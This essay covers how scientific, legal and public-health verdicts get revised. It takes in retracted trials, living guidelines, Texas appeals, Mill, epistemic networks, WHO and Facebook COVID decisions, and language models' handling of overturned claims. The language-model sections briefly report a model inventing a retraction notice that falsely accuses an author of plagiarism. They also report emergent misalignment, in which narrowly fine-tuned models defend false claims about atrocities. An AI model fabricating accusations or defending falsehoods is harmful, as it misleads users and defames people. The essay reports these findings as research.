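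People don't store reasons as thoroughly as Doyle's program. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, students given high scores rated their ability at the task higher than students given low scores rated theirs. In 1986 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people can't reasonably be expected to remember the grounds for everything they believe. His argument is a good defence of people who forget their reasons, but it applies poorly to a medical journal, which prints its reasons in a list of references.

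### What happens after a journal retracts a trial

Medicine has most of what a truth maintenance system needs. Reviews list the trials they pool, guidelines list the reviews they use, and the public Retraction Watch database records retractions. Medicine mainly lacks an automatic step that passes a trial's retraction on to the reviews and guidelines that rely on it.

*VITALITY*, the 2025 study that linked retracted trials to 157 guidelines, measured what happens without it. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* reports that the researchers found 1,330 retracted trials, of which reviewers had pooled 312 in 4,095 meta-analyses. The team reproduced 3,902 of these and recalculated them without the retracted trials:

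| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the estimated effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction, significance or both | 20.6% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

In about four-fifths of the meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed, usually because other trials supported it. Meta-analyses with few trials were more fragile. In 5% of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. One review pooled eight trials on whether the anti-nausea drug droperidol causes dizziness, and removing the retracted ones left no evidence on the question. A 2014 guideline for anaesthetists drew on this review when it described the safety of such drugs as well established.

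Bolland, Gamble and Grey mention an earlier study of 50 meta-analyses, by Daniele Fanelli and colleagues, which found that retractions had little influence. The two findings are closer than they sound, because most of the results in the larger study also held. An affected review does not always lead to bad advice either, and at least one of the guidelines did not use one of the affected results.

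Of the 847 reviews involved, 38% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included, so a search of the database could have found the retraction. The other reviews could only have been corrected later, and most were not. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an estimate that 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

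Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47% of the citations to a set of retracted nursing papers came at least a year after the retraction. That figure alone is weak evidence of whether retraction works, because it depends on how long each paper was available before and after. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, made a better comparison by matching 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. Two years afterwards they received 0.47 times as many, a relative fall of nearly two-thirds.

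Retraction has a substantial effect, and *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that it cut citations proportionally more for papers that had been highly cited. But the citations that remain seldom mention the retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a study of biomedical articles in which only 5.4% of the passages citing a retracted paper did so.

Mohasel Arjomandi's main result suggests how much doubt could reasonably spread automatically from a retracted paper to every paper that cites it. He followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from January 2024, when none of them had been retracted, until October 2026. Journals retracted 0.035% of those that cited no retracted paper and 0.27% of those that cited at least one. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited a retracted paper had roughly three times the odds of being retracted. Still, more than 99% of the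 papers with such a citation were not retracted in that time, and 84% of the papers that were retracted had none.

The retraction of a cited trial is also a crude measure of whether a paper's conclusions still hold, because the paper may cite the trial only in passing or to criticise it. A reference list shows which sources a paper mentions, but Doyle's program needs a record of which conclusions depend on each source. Meta-analyses come closer to providing this, because each one lists the trials behind its result and the weight given to each.

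### Living guidelines

A traditional guideline committee reviews its advice some years after publishing it. With a living guideline, staff search continually for new evidence, and the panel changes a recommendation as soon as the evidence justifies it. The WHO's COVID-19 guideline worked this way, which is how its advice on remdesivir could change within two years.

A living guideline shortens the time for which doctors rely on a discredited claim, but only if its staff look for retractions as well as new trials. Even then, it does not shorten the delay before a trial is retracted. In the VITALITY study, the median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted.

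It also costs more to run. Somebody has to pay for the searches for as long as the guideline is kept up to date, and panel members have to keep meeting and declaring their interests. Hospitals have to rewrite their protocols, and doctors may stop following advice that changes too often. Supporters therefore recommend the approach mainly for important questions where current evidence is weak and new studies are likely.

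Frequent checking also makes it more likely that an ineffective treatment will appear to work. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of this error. If researchers test the accumulating data ten times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one such error rises to about 19%. A panel that changed its advice at the first significant result would therefore make more mistakes than one that waited. The panel can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but it will then react more slowly.

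### Reopening convictions in Texas

Criminal courts have stronger reasons to resist reopening a verdict. Witnesses die or forget, and exhibits get lost, so a second trial after twenty years may be less accurate than the first. Victims' families also want the case to end. But juries often convict on scientific testimony, and the science can change.

In 2013, Texas passed a law, Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, that lets a prisoner challenge a conviction using relevant scientific evidence that was not available at his trial or that contradicts the science the prosecution relied on. The evidence must be admissible in court, and the prisoner must show that he would more likely than not have avoided conviction if the jury had heard it.

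Texas Defender Service, a group that represents prisoners facing execution, reported in 2024 that the state's highest criminal court had ruled on 74 applications in about ten years and granted relief in only about a fifth. Most of the successful applications involved DNA. About a third of the 74 came from people on death row, and none of those succeeded. Some of the failed claims may have been weak, and the figures do not show how many of those applicants were innocent. But refusing to correct a verdict does the most harm on death row, because an execution removes any chance of correcting it later.

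Judges disagreed sharply about such evidence in the case of Melissa Lucio. A jury sentenced her to death in 2008 for killing her two-year-old daughter, who she says fell down a staircase. In 2024 her trial judge found her "actually innocent", partly because new scientific evidence contradicted the prosecution's. According to CBS News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*, the high court rejected that finding in 2026 by five votes to four, saying the judge had relied too heavily on her side's account. A claim of innocence must meet a higher standard than one under Article 11.073. FOX 4's *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio’s bid for new trial* quotes a concurring judge who called Lucio's burden "herculean" and criticised her for giving up the chance to call live witnesses.

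Robert Roberson's case depends on shaken baby syndrome, the theory that certain injuries inside a baby's head and eyes show that the child was violently shaken. Many paediatricians still accept that shaking can cause such injuries, but critics have shown that illness and short falls can produce similar signs. A jury sentenced Roberson to death in 2003 for killing his two-year-old daughter, Nikki. The high court rejected an application he made under Article 11.073 in 2023. In 2024 it granted a new trial to Andrew Roark, whose conviction had rested on the same theory. In October 2025 it halted Roberson's execution and told the trial court to reconsider his case in light of Roark's.

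Davis Vanguard's *New Scientific Evidence Could Reopen Robert Roberson Death Penalty Case in Texas* (2026) reports that Roberson's lawyers want a hearing on the new science. The Innocence Project, which supports him, says that Nikki probably died of undiagnosed pneumonia and dangerous medication. The state's attorney answers that there was plenty of other evidence against him. In truth maintenance terms, the state is claiming that the conviction has a second support. This is hard to check because juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so no record shows which evidence the conviction depended on. The court has to estimate what the jury would have decided in 2003 if it had heard different experts.

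The trial court has moved slowly. KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reports that the defence filed its written arguments in June 2026, but the state missed the deadline and asked for more time. KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing* reports that on 4 December 2026, Roberson's lawyers told the court about another Texas shaken-baby case, dismissed in September after the prosecutor consulted a forensic expert and the medical examiner. They were still asking the court to set hearing dates.

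## What if acting on a verdict stops the evidence against it?

A system that is ready to withdraw a belief still has to find out that the belief is wrong. If it silences its critics, or if nobody tries the option it rejected, the evidence that would have changed its verdict may never appear.

### Mill on silencing an opinion

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against silencing critics in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Someone who bans an opinion because she is sure it is false decides the question for everyone else, without letting them hear the other side. Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility, though he does not object to her feeling sure.

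Mill expected critics to reply that governments have to act on what they believe. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. By the same reasoning, the critics would say, governments may ban opinions they honestly think harmful. Mill answered that people may presume an opinion true if everyone has had the chance to contest it and nobody has refuted it, but they may not assume its truth "for the purpose of not permitting its refutation". In his view, people are entitled to act on a belief only because others are free to contradict it, and even the best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

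Some people would protect a belief because it is useful, whether or not it is true. Mill replied that people can dispute a belief's usefulness as much as its truth, so a censor who relies on usefulness still assumes infallibility, but in judging usefulness instead of truth.

The charge of infallibility is too strong. A health minister may admit a 5% chance that a rumour is true and still ban it because she expects the ban to save lives. Mill's point about evidence is stronger. Suppose a system gives a claim a credence of 80%. Within ten years, free critics have an 80% chance of refuting the claim if it is false and a 10% chance of seeming to refute it if it is true. Ten years without a refutation should then raise the credence to about 95%, since 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04) = 0.947. But if the system has silenced the critics, no refutation would appear whether the claim was true or false, so the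 credence should stay at 80%.

### An option that nobody tries again

Evidence can also stop when everyone is free to speak. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price and learns only about the price he is charging. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this is often the same problem as choosing between two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. Rothschild showed that even a seller who experiments to maximise his expected profit may settle on the worse price and never find out.

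The simplest version has one option with a known success rate. Suppose a doctor knows that an old treatment works for half of her patients. A new one works for 60%, but she doesn't know this and starts by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. As soon as the new treatment's failures outnumber its successes, her estimate of its success rate falls below 50% and she drops it for good.

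Let x be the chance that this ever happens. The first patient is a failure with a chance of 0.4, and she drops the treatment at once. With a chance of 0.6 the first patient is a success, and the failures then have to gain two places. They must first draw level, which has a chance of x, and then go ahead, which again has a chance of x. So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The second is correct, because a treatment that succeeds more often than it fails may stay ahead for ever. The doctor therefore has a two-thirds chance of rejecting the better treatment, and most of that risk comes from the first patient.

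Her mistake lasts because she gets no more results from the new treatment, and the old one keeps working for half of her patients, as she expected. If the new treatment worked for only 40% of patients, she might accept it for a while, but its failures would be certain to overtake its successes eventually, after five patients on average. She would then stop using it, so in this example she corrects wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections.

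The reverse happens when everyone gets the accepted treatment and nobody knows what would happen without it. If 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 70% would have recovered untreated, doctors at a hospital that treats everyone see a steady 60% and have no reason to suspect harm. Doctors who recommended front sleeping were in a similar position, because most of the babies survived. A wrong rejection may be easier to correct if, for example, one country refuses a drug that its neighbours use, because it can read their results.

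### Communities that agree too quickly

The philosopher Kevin Zollman extended the problem to groups in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his simulations, each scientist uses whichever method she currently thinks is better and sees the results of the colleagues she is connected to. Communities that shared more results agreed sooner, but in some conditions they settled on the worse method more often.

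Suppose there are ten copies of this doctor. If they treat patients in turn, share every result and follow the joint tally, they act like one doctor and have a two-thirds chance of dropping the better treatment. If they work separately, the chance that all ten drop it is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Any who keep using it will gather evidence that could later persuade the others, but in the meantime, on average, nearly seven of the ten will have gone back to the worse treatment.

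In a 2010 paper, Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as a historical example. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954, E. D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won the Nobel Prize in 2005. If fewer researchers had accepted Palmer's result at once, somebody might have found the bacteria sooner. Zollman also found that scientists with stubborn initial opinions could protect a group from agreeing too early, but that groups whose members were both stubborn and isolated might never agree.

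Further testing has not supported the advice to share less. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied the settings of Zollman's models and found that sharing less helps only under narrow conditions, when the community is small, the scientists run few trials at a time, and the two methods are almost equally good. The paper calls reducing contact between scientists "a robustly poor recommendation". The ten doctors fit this pattern. If each treated 100 patients before they compared notes, they would have 1,000 results, and the chance that failures would outnumber successes would be practically zero. Sharing everything would then be both safe and faster.

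Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that a variety of approaches matters little for easy problems. He reports that in several experiments on hard problems, groups sometimes found better solutions when members saw less of each other's work, because they tried more things. He adds that methods of preserving variety tend to delay agreement, and some can split a community into hostile camps.

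Sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them is riskier than sharing results. Zollman illustrates this with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. The first three people say "red". The fourth draws two blue marbles and one red, but she knows the first person drew at least two reds. Between them they have drawn either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so she also says "red". Everyone after her reasons the same way, and nobody learns what the others drew, a problem they could solve by showing the marbles. The group can settle on the wrong colour without anyone being irrational, even if all the marbles together would have shown the right one.

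### The WHO and airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of infection-control science in the pandemic, recounts that the WHO's director-general had called the virus airborne at a press conference in February, then apologised for using a "military word" and said he meant droplets. Protective equipment was scarce around the world, so the WHO had good reason to want officials in some countries to stop wearing hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks.

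Some specialists already disagreed. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the aerosol scientists Junji Cao and Lidia Morawska had written a commentary warning that the virus could spread through the air. Two influential journals rejected it on the grounds that the authorities already knew how the virus spread. Thirty-six experts sent the WHO a petition on 1 April. WHO staff replied that airborne spread was mainly limited to procedures such as putting a tube down a patient's throat.

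The WHO changed its position in stages. After the experts published a further commentary in July, it acknowledged that aerosols, tiny particles that float in the air, could carry the virus. But WHYY's *WHO*, a report on the scientific brief the WHO issued that same week, was headlined with the claim that aerosols were "unlikely to be significant". According to CIDRAP, the WHO changed its web page on transmission in May 2021. That December, WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021) described airborne infection at conversational distance. The copy that the UK Covid inquiry published, WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2025), also describes infection at longer range in crowded or badly ventilated rooms.

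Part of the dispute was about words. According to Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over*, health officials reserved "aerosol" for particles of up to five microns (thousandths of a millimetre), a limit with no basis in modern science. The WHO now accepts that COVID-19 can spread over long distances, so the tweet was false even if "airborne" was meant as a technical term for diseases that do so.

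The denial may also have made evidence against it harder to find. If contact tracers believe that a virus spreads only at close range, they may test only people who sat within two metres of a patient. Every infection they find will then fit that belief, however many people caught the virus from across the room. The journals' editors had a similar effect when they treated the official verdict as a reason not to publish Cao and Morawska's challenge to it.

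The WHO did not silence anyone, however, and its critics got a first concession within about three months. They argue that those months mattered most, because governments were choosing control measures and the public was paying attention. They also say the delay caused many deaths. This is plausible, but CIDRAP's report gives no estimate, and the critics took part in the dispute they are judging. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, later called the delay her biggest regret.

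### Facebook and the origin of the virus

On 8 February 2021 Facebook extended the list of false claims it removed from its platforms to include, among others, the claim that people had made the COVID-19 virus. Guy Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a post the company kept updating, records its changes. FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* reports that Facebook had consulted the WHO and other health organisations, and had described the claim as "debunked". On 26 May Facebook stopped removing such posts, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

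Nobody had shown that the virus was man-made. Facebook had moved from "rejected" to "undecided", whereas the WHO had denied something that turned out to be true. Even if investigators later proved that the virus came from an animal, Facebook would still have been wrong in February to treat the question as closed, because it overestimated how much support the verdict had.

The policy also blurred the claim that the virus was made in a laboratory with the claim that it leaked from one. A virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having made it there, so evidence against genetic engineering is not evidence against a leak. Associated Press (2021) describes the ban as covering the claim that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab". A hurried user or moderator could easily have taken this to include a leak of a natural virus.

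The ban probably did little to stop scientists and governments from investigating, since they did not depend on Facebook for their evidence. It had more effect on what the public could infer, because a user who saw few posts about a man-made virus could not tell whether people had dropped the idea or moderators had deleted other posts about it.

By July 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had removed 25 million pieces of content about COVID-19, according to Fortune (2022). If 99% of those decisions were right, 250,000 were wrong. The errors would also cluster, because moderators following a mistaken rule delete every post that breaks it.

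### The case for enforcement

Some false health claims kill people quickly. In early 2020, several hundred people in Iran died from drinking methanol amid rumours that alcohol protected against COVID-19. Other claims do harm more slowly. In a study published in 2021, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States. In both countries, the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about 6 percentage points relative to a group that saw factual posts. The experiment measured people's intentions just after they saw the posts, and some may have been vaccinated anyway. But in a population of millions, even a small effect could lead to many deaths.

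Removing false posts may prevent little of this harm. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared vaccine posts on Facebook that fact-checkers had flagged as false with sceptical posts they had not flagged. They estimated that the unflagged posts did 46 times as much to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated, because far more people saw them. Many were accurate but misleading news stories, such as one about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

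Even Mill thought the state could sometimes punish speech. In his third chapter he argues that people should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The crowd may act before anyone can reply. Telling frightened people to drink methanol is similar. A claim about where a virus came from is much less like these cases. It may encourage hostility towards Chinese people, a serious harm, but there is usually time to reply, and knowing the origin matters for preventing the next pandemic.

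### The lock-in hypothesis

Large language models, programs that learn from human writing and answer questions in ordinary language, could create a new loop of this kind. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models absorb people's beliefs, repeat them to users who treat them as independent advice, and then learn from what those users write, so that people count their own opinions as fresh evidence.

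In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate a number. Everyone keeps making new measurements. The AI system combines what all the users believe and reports the result to them, and they combine it with their own measurements. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the system gives each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the system's. The group converges on the right number if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and is certain not to if it is above 1.

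This is because each trip round the loop multiplies the influence of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so repeated opinions fade and new measurements outweigh them. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21. After 50 trips, the earliest evidence has nearly 14,000 times its original influence, and new measurements can't outweigh it because they arrive at a steady rate.

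The theorem shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right number. If 100 people make independent errors, even their early measurements will average out close to the truth. The loop is dangerous when the early evidence misleads nearly everyone, as the choking story did in the 1950s, because better evidence then arrives too late to change the verdict.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from an internet debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, they had converged near one end of the scale on every topic. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the topics were mostly matters of opinion, so the simulations show that opinions converged, not that an error became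 entrenched.

The researchers analysed about 838,000 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. On these topics, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed frequent users individually, all six measures pointed to a fall in variety after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

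Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops in variety occurred. A new version of the program might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. A loss of variety is also an imperfect sign of error, since a group that discovers the truth loses variety too. The hypothesis is worth testing, but nobody has yet shown that a language model has locked a population into a false belief. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, and note that fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't depend on users could weaken the loop.

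### Keeping the evidence coming

The doctor could wait to drop the new treatment until failures outnumber successes by ten, which would cut her chance of wrongly rejecting it from 67% to 1.7%. If the treatment is worse, with a success rate of 40%, waiting this long loses about five recoveries on average, compared with half a recovery under her old rule. She could also keep giving a rejected treatment to one patient in 20. If it is worse, this loses one recovery in every 200 patients. If it is better, with a success rate of 60%, never returning to it loses 20 recoveries in every 200 patients.

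She may not want to take that risk, because it falls on her own patients while doctors everywhere benefit from the results. Zollman notes that people therefore tend to experiment less than would be best for the group. This is a reason for public bodies to pay for trials. A health service that accepts a treatment for everyone can also introduce it region by region in random order, so that the regions still waiting serve as a comparison group. Neither method is acceptable when the evidence of harm is strong. No one should put babies to sleep on their fronts to gather more data, but researchers can still record what happens when parents do so anyway.

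Dissent needs protection too. The findings of Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists should share their results freely, while funders keep some of them working on ideas that most have rejected. Mill pointed out that the Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint. He also thought that people need to hear objections from those who believe them, since someone playing a part may not make the best case. In *Guardians of the Truth*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that chemists don't need to punish people who doubt that atoms exist, because anyone can repeat the experiments. Relying on repeated experiments works less well when they are slow or costly, as in a new pandemic, so critics then need more protection.

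A system can also act on a claim without suppressing its critics, although this leaves the people it protects from false claims with fewer options. In March 2020 the WHO could have asked countries to save scarce respirators for hospital staff while saying that it did not yet know how far the virus spread through the air. Facebook could have left up posts about a man-made virus and attached the WHO's assessment to them. If a post is dangerous enough to remove, a platform can still keep a copy for researchers, publish its reasons and set a date for reviewing the rule. Facebook was able to reverse its policy within four months partly because other people were still investigating. A government that banned the claim and controlled the laboratories might have had no new evidence to review.

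When a verdict changes, the correction needs more publicity than the original claim. Zollman describes a model by Travis LaCroix, Anders Geil and Cailin O'Connor in which people pass on a correction only if they had picked up the false claim, so the correction reaches fewer people. The WHO posted its denial in capital letters on Twitter, but made part of its correction by editing a web page.

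## How do language models deal with overturned claims?

When a correction circulates less widely than the claim it corrects, a large language model has less text to learn it from. Developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its answers. The collection includes documents from before and after a claim was overturned, and most of the older ones don't indicate that later evidence overturned it. The collection also ends at a cutoff date, so the weights contain nothing about claims overturned after that date.

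Suppose 1,000 documents a year repeat a claim for 20 years, until researchers overturn it. After that, nobody repeats the claim, and 2,000 documents a year correct it. If a model's training text ends one year after the reversal, it contains 20,000 documents for the old claim and 2,000 against it. The numbers become equal only after ten years. A model's predictions also depend on phrases such as "doctors once thought", and developers can favour better sources. A model is most likely to repeat the old claim when the reversal is recent or when few people wrote about it.

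*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of old Polish texts and the models trained on it, cites research from 2021 showing that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that size alone does not fix this. Luu and colleagues (2022) found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note that a model's reported training cutoff can differ from its effective one, so a user cannot assume that the weights reflect a claim overturned shortly before the reported date.

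### Recognising retracted papers

Retractions are a convenient test because they are dated and publicly recorded, though a retracted paper's conclusion may still be true. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that can run offline: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. He chose 161 papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before any of the models' training cutoffs. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, which made the models' training data more likely to mention the retractions. He gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it and, if so, why.

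GPT OSS recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have agreed on fewer than one. All three missed 125 retractions (78%). Even the correct answers usually came with a wrong explanation. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma's answer mentioned fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper misreported where the materials came from, how the team measured them and how it processed the data.

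The models rarely reported a retraction that had not happened. Thelwall asked them the same question about some 34,000 unretracted articles. Given titles and abstracts, they wrongly reported a retraction in 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers, or about 0.06%. In a run with full texts, a model backed up one such error with an invented retraction notice that accused the author of plagiarism and listed the papers supposedly copied.

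At these rates, a model's answer of "retracted" is much more informative than "not retracted". Suppose journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 papers, and a model recognises 15% of the retractions, the average for the three models. It flags 30 retracted papers and about 60 others. A flag raises the chance that a paper has been retracted from 0.2% to about 33%, which is a good reason to look it up. An answer of "not retracted" lowers the chance only from 0.2% to 0.17%.

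The wording of the question may have lowered the scores, because the models were told to answer from the title and abstract, and many answers mentioned only that the text contained no sign of a retraction. All three models are also weaker than the leading commercial models of 2026, most of which can check a paper's status online. But an earlier study, by Thelwall and four colleagues in 2025, had a similar result, suggesting that models might never take a retraction into account when answering a related question. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of another model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, answering confidently without allowing for later revisions or retractions, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

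A model that has no record of a retraction might still spot the mistake that led to it. Thelwall also tested this, asking models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek in 58% to 86%. When he checked 30 of the articles, some of the supposed errors were not errors, others were trivial, and only two were plausible. A check that flags nearly every paper cannot identify the few that will be overturned. The automated methods in the SCORE programme did not reliably forecast replications either.

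### What retrieval can and cannot fix

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which the program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the question before the model answers. These can include documents published after the model's training cutoff, and the correction itself. Thelwall's comparison group accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full texts, the models identified them as retracted in eight cases out of nine. A model that rarely recalls a retraction can therefore usually recognise one that is labelled in the text it is given.

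Retrieval helps a language model recognise a retracted paper only if the page it finds is labelled as retracted. An archived copy may date from before the retraction, and many medical reviews and guidelines still rely on retracted trials, so a search can return a current, official page that repeats a withdrawn result. Retrieval also does nothing if the model does not search, and it cannot find a reversal that has not happened yet.

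When a model retrieves documents, its verdict on a claim also depends on which sources are chosen. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), researchers built custom chatbots with reference documents from fringe science and found it easy to produce misleading answers. They argue that scientists judge a claim partly by knowing which colleagues to trust, which scientists learn mostly from conversations that models can't access. The researchers chose misleading documents on purpose, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary web search is as dangerous.

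A chatbot that searches only trusted sources can still repeat their mistakes. In 1975, a chatbot limited to standard medical advice would have told parents to lay babies on their fronts, advice that was later reversed. If models wrote many of the pages a chatbot retrieves, its searches could also contribute to the feedback loop in the lock-in hypothesis.

### Reading truth from a model's internal states

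A model's answer can depend on the wording of the question or the role the model is playing, so some researchers look inside the model. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these for many statements labelled true or false, then fit a linear probe. This is a formula that multiplies each number by a fixed amount and adds up the results, so that true statements get high scores and false ones low scores. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a probe on the twelfth layer of the small model Llama-3-8B sorted clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy.

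The main doubt about a probe meant to detect truth in a language model is that it may instead detect what the training text treats as true. The two match for most statements, so we can't tell from high accuracy which one the probe detects. They differ when nearly everyone accepts something false, which is also when a truth detector would be most useful.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a model could learn to separate true statements from false ones. They suggest that falsehoods tend to appear near other falsehoods, so a model that detects one can better predict what comes next. In an existing set of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of the mentions of events were definitely false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time (0.021²). The observed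 rate was about 0.09%, roughly twice as high.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a very small model on artificial sequences of two facts, either both correct or both random. The model first memorised the facts. Later its activations began to separate correct sequences from random ones, because doing so improved its predictions of the second fact. In these data, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. If most of the sequences had paired France with Rome, the model would have encoded Rome as the correct capital. The researchers acknowledge that real models are far more complicated, but their result shows that a model can form a clear internal distinction between "true" and "false" even when nothing connects that distinction to the world.

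*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides evidence that seems to favour probes. The researchers had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they used 120 false claims the character would probably have believed, such as that an ether carries light, and 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

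After extra training on 300 in-character examples, Llama played its roles fluently, but the probe's average score for the old beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. The average for claims that people accepted then and still accept was 0.86. The researchers also had the model assert a claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the old beliefs 14% of the time and the true claims 65% of the time.

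The model hardly ever defended the false claims that its character would have rejected (0.5%), so it must have some information about what people in each period believed. This is indirect evidence that a model could help to date a claim's acceptance, but it is not strong, because other language models wrote and checked the lists of period beliefs, and all the models could share the same mistakes about a period. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction in Llama's activations that separates a period's accepted beliefs from its rejected ones is almost exactly at right angles to the direction that separates true from false. The activations therefore distinguish "people believed this in 1880" from "this is true".

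That does not settle the doubt about probes, because these models were trained on text that already describes the ether as a mistake. A probe that detected only today's consensus would have given the same result. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track how coherent or how likely a statement is. A harder test would check whether a probe gives lower scores to claims that researchers overturned after the model's training cutoff than to equally popular claims that survived.

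Training can also change a model's probe scores when the facts have not changed. In emergent misalignment, a model that receives extra training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. After such training, Llama's probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time. A probe may reveal that a model's answer conflicts with its internal representation of a claim, but it does not detect the error when the two agree and are both wrong.

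### Models trained only on old text

To study how a claim looked before it was overturned, a researcher might tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the later events are connected to the question only by cause and effect. Modern training can also distort the past. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study in economic history, warns that modern models place "ether" and "phlogiston" (a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off) far from other scientific terms, although scientists of the time treated them as equally respectable.

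Several teams have therefore trained models only on text from before a given date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists series of such models, such as Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

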